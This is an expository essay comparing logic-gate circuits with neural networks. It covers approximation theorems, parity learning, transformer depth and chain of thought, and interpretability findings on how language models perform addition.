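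McCulloch and Pitts warned that one cannot infer a unique network from observed behaviour, because indefinitely many networks with different connections can produce the same behaviour. A language model that adds correctly may therefore have little in common with the chain of full adders above.

### Whether a machine built from gates is emergent

The adder is clearly emergent only in the broadest sense, in that the 72 gates can add as a group but no single gate can. Like Chalmers's COBOL programmer, the engineers get out only what they put in. The adder is not weakly emergent as Bedau defined the term, because the proof by cancelling carries derives its behaviour from its wiring without simulating any sums.

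A programmable computer complicates this verdict. If it is running the Game of Life, the fate of a pattern can be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, even though the designers verified every part of the processor. This emergence belongs to the process that the program carries out. The gates contribute nothing to it, because it would be the same on any other hardware or with pencil and paper.

There is also no critical number of gates at which computation begins. One gate computes NAND, five can add two bits, nine can add three, and each further full adder lets the circuit add numbers one binary digit longer. Particular tasks do have minimum sizes. XOR, for example, needs at least four NAND gates. A machine that can run stored programs differs in kind from an adder, but adding gates is not enough to produce one. A designer has to include memory and control, and the same number of gates arranged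 without them could not run stored programs.

Anderson's examples differ from logic circuits in how their order arises. In a crystal, a huge number of similar atoms settle into an order that nobody arranged, and that order is sharp only because there are so many of them. If the crystal is melted and cooled slowly, the same kind of order returns, even though the individual atoms have changed places. An adder depends on its specific wiring, so if someone reconnected its wires at random, it would not regain the ability to add, however long they waited. "More is different" is therefore a poor summary of what gates show, because more gates make a difference only when someone, or some process, has found a wiring that uses them.

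## Representing a function and learning it

The engineers used their knowledge of carries to wire the adder, but a neural network gets its parameters from training. Saying that a network "can" compute a function may therefore mean that some setting of its parameters computes it (expressivity), or that a training procedure finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computation (learnability). The comparison with NAND gates bears only on expressivity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, covers expressivity and learnability in separate chapters, using largely separate mathematics.

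### Universal approximation

For networks that work with continuous quantities, the counterpart of functional completeness is a family of results called universal approximation theorems. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved one of the best known. It covers networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output, which compute

*G*(*x*) = Σⱼ *α*ⱼ *σ*(*y*ⱼ · *x* + *θ*ⱼ).

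Here *x* is a list of inputs between 0 and 1, *y*ⱼ holds the weights of neuron *j*, *θ*ⱼ is its bias, and *α*ⱼ is the weight on its output in the final sum. The function *σ* can be any continuous function that approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones, like a smoothed version of the perceptron's jump. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function *f* of the inputs and any tolerance *ε* above zero, some sum of this form stays within *ε* of *f* at every point.

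This is plausible for a single input because a neuron with very large weights is almost a step, so a sum of such neurons is almost a staircase, and a staircase with enough steps can follow any continuous curve. If the slope of the curve is never steeper than 1, about 50 steps keep the error near 0.01.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published a similar theorem in the same year, and mathematicians later extended the result to every continuous *σ* that is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail for the same kind of reason that AND and OR gates do. If every neuron squares its total, a sum of neurons is a polynomial of degree at most two, no matter how many neurons there are.

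The theorem leaves out three things that matter in practice. The first is size, since Cybenko placed no limit on the number of neurons or the size of their weights. The staircase needs 50 steps for one input, but a grid equally fine in each of 20 inputs has 50²⁰ cells, or about 10³⁴. Some functions of 20 inputs have much smaller approximations, but the theorem does not identify them.

The approximation theorems also don't show how to find a network's weights from data. Cybenko's proof supposes that sums of sigmoids cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't produce any weights. Other proofs do construct a network, but they start from a complete description of *f*, whereas a learning algorithm has only examples. Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few neurons, or the lack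 of a definite relationship between input and output. That is correct, but "inadequate learning" covers most of the difficulty.

Fourier series, which are sums of sines and cosines, are universal too, and Cybenko described his result as a generalisation of approximation by them. His theorem therefore can't explain why neural networks do so much better than Fourier series on photographs or text.

### Most functions need enormous logic circuits

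The size of a logic circuit can be defined precisely. Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) introduced a counting argument that nearly every Boolean function requires an extremely large circuit. The argument does not depend on analyzing any particular function.

A truth table for *n* bits has 2ⁿ rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. There are 16 functions of two bits and 256 of three. For 30 bits, the table has about 1.07 billion rows, and the number of functions is 2 raised to that number.

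In a logic circuit of 20 million NAND gates, each gate takes its two inputs from the 30 input bits and the outputs of the other gates. That gives about 200 trillion possible pairs per gate, which is fewer than 2⁴⁸. The whole circuit can therefore be wired in fewer than 2 to the power of 960 million ways, since 48 × 20 million is 960 million. Each wiring computes at most one function, so even if every wiring computed a different one, they would cover less than one in 2 to the power of 113 million of the possible functions.

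This count is too high because it lists the same circuit again each time its gates are renumbered. Correcting for that raises the bound to about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, or roughly 36 million for *n* = 30. A simpler count in the lecture notes *tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* gives only 2ⁿ/(3*n*), or about 12 million. Umans's version of the theorem, in *Circuit Lower Bounds*, is that a function picked at random almost certainly needs a number of gates proportional to 2ⁿ/*n*. No function needs many more than that.

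By the same reasoning, a neural network with 16-bit parameters needs at least 67 million of them to have enough settings for every function of 30 bits. Many networks are larger than that. For 60 bits, which is only a few words of text, it would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ parameters, far more than any existing network has. Every real network can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of its inputs, whatever values its parameters take.

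It is very hard to identify a specific function that needs a large logic circuit. Umans gives 4.5*n* gates, for an input of *n* bits, as the best lower bound known for any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For 30 bits that is 135 gates. Nearly all the functions that people have reason to compute may need only small circuits, or mathematicians may lack the tools to prove otherwise. In either case, the existence of a small circuit for a task doesn't mean that training can find it.

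### Three hidden bits among fifty

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone secretly picks three positions in a string of 50 bits. A learner sees random strings, each labelled with the parity of the three hidden bits, and must work out how to label new ones. Parity of three bits is two XORs in a row, so eight NAND gates can compute it. The hard part is finding which three bits to connect, because there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible triples.

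Twenty examples are usually enough to identify the right triple. A wrong triple gives the correct label on half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong triples. A program can test all 19,600 triples almost instantly.

Gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters described earlier, has more difficulty because finding only some of the hidden bits does not improve accuracy. If the bits are written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, parity becomes multiplication, and the label for hidden bits *a*, *b* and *c* is *abc*. Someone who has found *a* and *b* might guess *ab*, but *ab* equals *abc* exactly when *c* is +1, which happens half the time, so the guess is no better than a coin toss. No single bit or pair of bits has any correlation with the label, and neither does a triple with two right bits and one wrong one.

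A network's output depends a little on every bit, and it could in principle pick up a faint trace of the answer without guessing triples. Fourier analysis limits the strength of that trace. If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. The average squared correlation with the 19,600 candidate triples is therefore at most 1/19,600, and the typical correlation is at most 1/140, or about 0.007. Training has to detect a signal of about that size among random noise.

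With 25 hidden bits among 50, 96 NAND gates still compute the parity, but there are 126 trillion candidate sets and the typical correlation is below one part in 11 million. Detecting a correlation that small would take on the order of 100 trillion examples. Results of this type, called statistical-query lower bounds, apply to any method that learns only from averages over examples, measured with limited precision. Ordinary gradient descent nearly fits that description, although theorists have constructed artificial networks in which the bound does not apply to it.

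Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how well real networks learn parities. They trained two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual activation functions, small transformers, and several other designs, drawing new random strings at every step. The strings were 10 to 30 bits long, with two to four hidden bits. With a well-chosen step size, every design learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random starts. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length, with an exponent that increased with the number of hidden bits. This is close to the best that the statistical-query bound allows.

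The error in these runs typically stayed near 50 per cent for most of training and then fell abruptly to zero. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the hidden bits had been growing gradually during the plateau, while both the error and the loss stayed almost flat. They therefore rejected the explanation that the network searches at random until it finds the right bits.

A calculation for one neuron shows how this can happen. Early in training, the weight on a given bit changes roughly in proportion to the average of three numbers multiplied together: the label, the bit, and 1 if the neuron is active or 0 if it isn't. Suppose the bit is *a*, one of the hidden three. Since *a* times *a* is 1, multiplying the label *abc* by *a* leaves *bc*, a product of two bits. Multiplying the label by an irrelevant bit *d* gives *abcd*, a product of four. A neuron that adds up its inputs and compares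 the total with a threshold is more strongly correlated with products of two bits than with products of four.

For a neuron that weighs all 50 bits equally and is active when at least 29 of them are +1, the average push is about 0.005 for each hidden bit and only 0.0002 in size for each of the others. In a batch of 100 examples, random noise is about 0.04, much larger than either push. Over 100,000 examples, the noise falls to about 0.0013, so the three hidden bits stand out.

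The process also speeds up, because the neuron's activity depends more on the hidden bits as their weights grow. At the extreme, a neuron active only when all three bits are +1 receives an average push of 1/8 on each of their weights, 25 times the original. So error can fall suddenly after a period of slow growth in the weights, without a sudden cause.

In a later essay, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The comparison is not exact, because the height of a failed jump can be measured directly. During the plateau, the parity network's outputs show almost no progress, even on a graded measure such as the loss, so the progress can be seen only in the weights.

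### Hardness from cryptography

Parity with clean labels is hard to learn by gradient descent but easy to learn by solving linear equations. Each example gives one equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which of the 50 bits determine the label. Slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to find those bits with school algebra, even if there are 25 of them. This method fails if a small share of the labels is wrong, because combining equations also combines their errors. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the noisy version when the label depends on many bits, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

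Some functions have small logic circuits but probably can't be learned in practice by any method. Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, derived this from the security of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Decryption with the private key takes little computation, so a small logic circuit with that key built in can do it.

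If the public-key encryption scheme is secure, no general learning method can discover every function with a modest logic circuit from examples. With such a method, an eavesdropper could learn to decrypt messages by choosing their own, encrypting them with the public key, and using the pairs of encrypted and original messages as examples. Kearns and Valiant showed that the conclusion holds even for networks of threshold units, which are essentially perceptrons, with a small fixed number of layers.

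The result depends on unproved assumptions, for example that factoring certain large numbers is hard. It also concerns learning methods that must work for every function in a class. But if the assumptions are right, better training will never completely close the gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn.

### Fixed depth and written-out steps

The gate analogy obscures a further limit on expressivity, because engineers build a new logic circuit for each input length. In an adder for 1,000-bit numbers, a carry may have to pass through all 1,000 full adders. Better designs shorten this path, but for many problems the circuit's depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, still grows with the length of the input.

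Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel and can move information between them. A longer input requires more calculations in each layer but no more layers, so one pass through a trained transformer has a fixed depth.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that logic circuits of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer with limited-precision internal numbers computes in one pass. The circuits need threshold gates, and the number of gates may grow as some power of the input length. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, which includes addition, multiplication and, because threshold gates can count, parity. Fixed depth alone therefore can't explain a language model's failure to add long numbers in one pass.

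Most computer scientists believe that some problems made up of many dependent steps are outside TC⁰. One is working out where each of five objects in a row ends up after a long list of rearrangements is applied in order. Another is working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit from a written description. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can compute the output of every NAND machine, whatever its size, from a description of its wiring in a single pass. Nobody has proved that either problem is outside TC⁰, and complexity theorists can't yet rule out that TC⁰ contains far harder problems.

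The limit also applies only as inputs grow without bound. Combining the rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds for 1,024 of them, and doubling the list adds one round. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers whose depth grows this slowly can track such sequences and determine whether two points in a network of links are connected. For a list of fixed length, a few more layers may be enough.

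A model can also write down intermediate steps, which researchers call chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a fixed-depth transformer that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything that a logic circuit of *T* gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and later passes look it up. In this setting the comparison with NAND gates is close again, though the computation now relies on the written text as well as the layers.

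This result, too, is about expressivity. Written steps can also make a function easier to learn, if the training data contain them. In the problem of three hidden bits, suppose each example includes the parity of the first two hidden bits along with the final answer. The learner can then search 1,225 candidate pairs, followed by 48 candidates for the third bit, instead of 19,600 triples. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn long parities in a single gradient update when training supplies the correct intermediate parities. They also showed that gradient methods of limited precision need a great many updates without these steps. In the main version of the result, though, a teacher who already knows the hidden bits provides the steps. Text written by people contains worked steps for arithmetic,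 but not for problems that nobody has solved.

### Natural tasks

Despite these results, gradient descent has produced models that translate, write programs and add. The usual explanation is that natural tasks are far from the worst case. A function picked at random has no pattern, so its values on the examples give no information about its values elsewhere, and no learner could do better than memorise. The chain of full adders is so small because addition does have a pattern.

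Hidden parity also has a small logic circuit, so circuit size can't fully explain why some functions are easier to learn than others. Hidden parity is hard to learn partly because each bit in the strings is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit is instead 1 with probability three quarters, and there are three hidden bits, each hidden bit has a correlation of about 0.22 with the label, while irrelevant bits have none. A learner can then find the hidden bits one at a time by simple counting. Real data are rarely as balanced as the strings in the parity problem.

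Much recent theoretical work is aimed at finding the property that makes natural functions learnable. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, propose that the functions of practical interest are built up from simple functions that each depend on only a few inputs. They argue that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has this form. This helps explain how a deep network of reasonable size can represent such functions. But it is too weak to explain why training succeeds, because 25-bit parity and decryption are hard to learn even though both can also be computed in simple steps with two inputs each. The paper leaves important questions about learnability open.

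Another body of theory explains why training reaches a low loss. If a network is wide enough and its parameters start at a suitable scale, each parameter barely moves during training. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, for which gradient descent provably works. Zhao notes that such theorems may explain convergence without explaining how a network learns features. Feature learning matters for hidden parity. A linear model with 1,000 fixed features can capture, on average, at most about 5 per cent of the variation in a hidden three-bit parity of 50 bits, because the 19,600 possible parities are uncorrelated with each other. Barak and colleagues' networks succeeded with as few as 10 neurons on shorter strings because training changed what those neurons responded to.

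A more promising account concerns the order in which a network can learn the parts of a task. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, studied targets such as *a* + *ab* + *abc*, again with bits written as +1 and −1. The network learns *a* first because *a* is the only single bit correlated with the target. Once its neurons depend on *a*, the term *ab* becomes easier to detect, and then *abc*. They proposed that training time depends mainly on the leap, the largest number of new bits that the network must learn together. The leap is one for this sum and three for *abc* by itself.

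Addition in text offers steps of this sort. In 347 + 215 = 562, the last digit depends only on the 7 and the 5. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, learning the rule for last digits can reduce the loss on that token from about 2.3, the loss for a blind guess among ten digits, to almost zero. The model can make this improvement before it can handle carries. It is an open question how much of ordinary text has this structure, so the staircase remains a plausible hypothesis about language models, supported by theorems about much simpler targets.

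## What trained networks look like inside, compared with digital circuits

Engineers can see how an adder works from its wiring diagram. Nobody has such a diagram for a language model that adds, so researchers reconstruct its method from the model's parameters and the activity of its neurons. They call this research mechanistic interpretability, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Addition is a convenient test case because everyone agrees on the right answers and knows several ways to reach them.

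### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 36 + 59. Most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate the first, using a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The second model replaces the neurons with 30 million "features". Few of these are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers calculated which active features influenced which others, drew the result as a diagram, and checked it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

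The diagram for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The second computes the last digit exactly. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate picks out the right one if it is off by less than 5.

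No step in this diagram corresponds to the carry in a full adder; the 9 in the tens place comes from the estimate. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add separately. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

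The imitation these diagrams rely on is imperfect, and the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied neurons directly and found something similar. They tested four models with public parameters, mainly Llama3-8B, on arithmetic with numbers up to 300. Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

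For addition, six attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were enough to bring the two numbers and the plus sign together. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer, and about 200 in each layer (1.5 per cent) were enough. The learned circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. That figure comes from problems the model solved correctly, so it describes the model's successes better than its mistakes.

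Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. In 226 − 68, one is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others because the first number is even. Each makes some answers a little more likely, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern of this kind. When the researchers disabled every neuron of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems.

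They also examined snapshots of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during its training. The heuristics accumulated gradually and already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest snapshot that could do it well. They found no sign that these heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

Heuristics, or rough rules, can combine into an exact method. For example, if one rule narrows a sum to numbers ending in 8 and another to numbers between 150 and 159, the sum must be 158. Unlike a digital adder, the model is not guaranteed to combine its rules correctly every time. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right. When it got an arithmetic problem wrong, the matching heuristic neurons gave the correct answer less support than when it got one right. A shortage of rules was not the cause, because the problems it got wrong matched slightly more of these neurons on average.

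Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. Adding two numbers then works like turning the hand of a clock. To add 36 and 59, for example, the circle that repeats every 10 has 36 degrees per unit, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum lands at 342 degrees, the position of 95.

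The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle for last digits. A slightly imprecise reading of the largest circle gives the approximate size, and the smaller circles determine the exact answer.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, a problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activity at a single layer with the activity from the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 8.3. Restoring only the part captured by the line and circles, which takes nine quantities to describe, raised it by 7.2, while using a polynomial with a similar number of terms raised it by 3.1. The line and circles worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so they are probably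 only part of how the models represent numbers.

These accounts may describe the same activity at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting a position on the circle that repeats every 10, and one that responds to a range could be detecting a position on the line or the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circular features play a role, but only as part of a more complicated mechanism.

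The choice of level affects whether addition is emergent in the sense of having a compressed description. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence so far points towards "Rube Goldberg logic", a collection of contrivances with no short summary, and a list of 3,200 neurons fits that description. Nine quantities that can replace most of the activity behind a number are a much better candidate for coarse-graining, but they apply only to small sums. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums below 100 right in one study and 23 per cent of sums of numbers up to 300 in the other. Differences in the prompts may explain part of that gap. A digital adder, by contrast, can use the same design for numbers of any length.

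### Restoring the signal

Engineers can connect gates in very long chains because each gate cleans up the signal it receives. In a classic family of 5-volt chips, a gate outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate treats anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything of at least 2.0 volts as a 1. A signal can therefore pick up 0.4 volts of noise between gates and the next gate will still output a clean signal, so noise doesn't build up however long the chain is.

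The mathematician John von Neumann considered the harder case in which the gates themselves sometimes fail. In *Probabilistic Logics*, his 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts, he carried each bit on a bundle of wires instead of a single one. Suppose a fraction *x* of the wires in a bundle carry a 1. Pair them at random with wires from a copy of the bundle, and put a NAND gate on each pair. A fraction 1 − *x*² of the gates will then output 1. A second round of NAND gates turns this into

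1 − (1 − *x*²)² = 2*x*² − *x*⁴.

This moves *x* towards 1 if it is above about 0.618, and towards 0 if it is below. A bundle that is 90 per cent ones becomes 96.4 per cent ones, then 99.5 per cent. A bundle that is 10 per cent ones falls to 2 per cent, then to less than 0.1 per cent. Von Neumann calculated that if each gate fails less than about once in a hundred uses, a machine can be made as reliable as desired by using large enough bundles.

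The chips that run a language model also restore their voltages, so they carry out its multiplications as intended. But that doesn't protect quantities the network itself computes, such as a carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a clear difference from an adder in this respect. They tested Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

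The model writes its answer from left to right, so at each digit it needs the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. Wen and colleagues measured how close those columns are to producing a carry by adding up their column sums, each divided by the appropriate power of ten. The true carry is the whole-number part of the result. In 2,347 + 5,652, for example, the amount flowing into the thousands column is

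9/10 + 9/100 + 9/1,000 = 0.999,

so the carry is 0. Change the first number to 2,348 and the amount becomes 1.000, so the carry is 1.

A full adder's carry is either 0 or 1, but the activity in Qwen's last layer varied smoothly with this amount, and the model's mistakes clustered where the amount was close to a whole number. That is roughly what would happen if the model estimated the amount with a typical error of 0.05 and rounded down. The carry would then almost never be wrong for an amount of 0.5, but it would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time for 0.9 and about a third of the time for 0.98. The researchers call this error "noise", but the network gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding effects, so the 0.05 describes how far its estimates are off across many problems.

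The carry was also the weakest part of the calculation. Qwen got 86.3 per cent of digits right. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a network's activity, to recover the column sums and the carries. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry produced the correct digit 96.0 per cent of the time, but combining the true column sum with the probe's carry did so only 90.5 per cent of the time.

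Trained networks have some protection against internal errors. A Hopfield network settles into the nearest stored pattern, which is a form of signal restoration. Neurons that output zero when their total is negative remove some small errors. Language models also have redundancy, and Llama3-8B kept most of its accuracy when it lost one type of heuristic. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer often partly compensated. None of these mechanisms pushes every intermediate result back to one of two clean values.

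A model works more like a digital circuit when it writes down intermediate steps. To write "carry 1", it has to choose a definite token, and later passes read that token with no trace of how close the choice was. This keeps small errors from building up between steps, but it can't correct a wrong choice.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that the quality of a model's written steps affects its accuracy. Dalton tested three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on two-, four- and six-digit addition. Developers had trained the last version by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. When Dalton gave each version's written reasoning to the others, all of them answered more accurately with reasoning from the last version. Even for the last version, writing steps improved accuracy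 by only 6.2 percentage points over answering directly, and it often failed to finish six-digit problems.

### Parts that keep their function

Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The first assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he is interrupted. The second builds stable groups of ten parts, then combines those. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker finishes a watch in about four of every 100,000 attempts, and Simon estimated that he would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as the second. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more strongly within their own groups than across them.

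A full adder is an extreme case of a self-contained part. Only its three inputs can affect it, and it works the same way in every column of an addition. An engineer can therefore check it once and use it everywhere.

Language models reuse some of their parts too. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement ended. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The model seems to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model was using the feature to add.

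Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a less obvious kind of reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts that to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted around it.

This looks like a module, though *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against imagining a single self-contained one. The mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found consists of several circles, with periods from 2 to 100, and no single circle determines the answer. A digital adder also has many parts, so a better comparison is whether the mechanism has clear boundaries that let one change a part and predict the effect. In Llama3-8B, of the neurons important to at least one of two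 arithmetic operations, an average of 54 per cent were important to both, so the two sets are neither a single module nor two separate ones.

Changing the carry is the most direct test. In an adder, an engineer can force the wire that brings in a carry to 1, and the answer changes exactly as the rules of addition predict. Dalton attempted the equivalent in Olmo. Probes could read the carry from the model's activity. Dalton then swapped the relevant activity between pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that the swap should change a single digit of the answer. A method that learns from examples which part of the activity to swap produced the expected answer in 1 of 64 cases in the first version of the model and 8 of 64 in the last. Replacing all the activity of eight tokens at one layer failed in all 64 attempts.

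Wen and colleagues had more success making Qwen switch to the next digit by pushing its last-layer activity towards that of cases with a larger carry. But those cases also had a different output digit, so the push may have changed the digit directly rather than through the carry. Dalton's failures don't prove that Olmo has no usable carry, because the swaps may have been in the wrong place or the model may spread the carry over many components. According to Dalton, no earlier study of a language model had found a mechanism that lets someone change a digit, get the resulting carry right and leave the rest of the calculation intact.

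### Three features in two neurons

Each gate in an adder performs one function, so an engineer can label its output. Neurons in a trained network often can't be labeled this way. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity.

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C, with only two neurons. It can give each feature its own pattern:

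- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, the three features' patterns are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If several features are active, their patterns add up. For simplicity, the neurons here can take negative values. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the two products, and changes the total to zero if it is negative.

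| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the readings are perfect. With two, the right features still show up in the readings, but at half strength. With all three, the patterns cancel, and the readings are the same as when no features are active.

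A network can store more features than it has neurons with little interference if the features are rarely active together. If three features are each active independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more coincide about three times in 10,000, so storing the third causes almost no interference. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide half the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that they stored more features than they had neurons when features were rarely active. When features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest.

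Large networks have room for far more features. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 3 per cent, so the space can hold many more than 1,000 features if few are active at the same time.

In the example, neuron 1 takes part in all three features, so no single label describes it, and disabling neuron 2 would damage both B and C. By contrast, an adder in a processor performs addition in every program that uses it. Superposition may also contribute to the problem with carries. Wen and colleagues suggest that overlapping features limit how precisely a model can represent a quantity, though they did not test this separately.

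### Knowing the parts and combining them

A machine with modular parts and clean signals that does each step correctly will also do the steps correctly in sequence. Early large language models often failed at this. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts, such as the telephone code of the country where a celebrity was born, and also asked for each fact separately. Even when a model answered both single-fact questions correctly, it got the combined question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but this gap did not shrink. It narrowed when the researchers had the models write out and answer the intermediate question first.

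Part of the reason may be the order of a transformer's layers. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found that models often identify the intermediate answer only in later layers, after the layers that could look up the next fact have already run. They corrected many of the failures by copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one. An engineer who needs the same part at two points in a logic circuit puts in two copies, but training may store a fact in only one place.

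Models can combine facts in a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin, perhaps a memorised association, was active at the same time.

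Language models failed more often on longer calculations. Dziri and colleagues reported in the 2023 study *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on many multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed almost completely on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from training and had not learned a general procedure.

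These tests came before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three-digit multiplication is no longer a serious test for such models, but they still have trouble with long problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Its rules stay the same as disks are added, but *n* disks require at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed completely by about ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, even when the prompt included the algorithm. Critics pointed out that some of the other puzzles had no solution and that writing out every move ran into limits on answer length. The study is better evidence of how well models from early 2025 could carry out long procedures without error than of whether they understood the rules.

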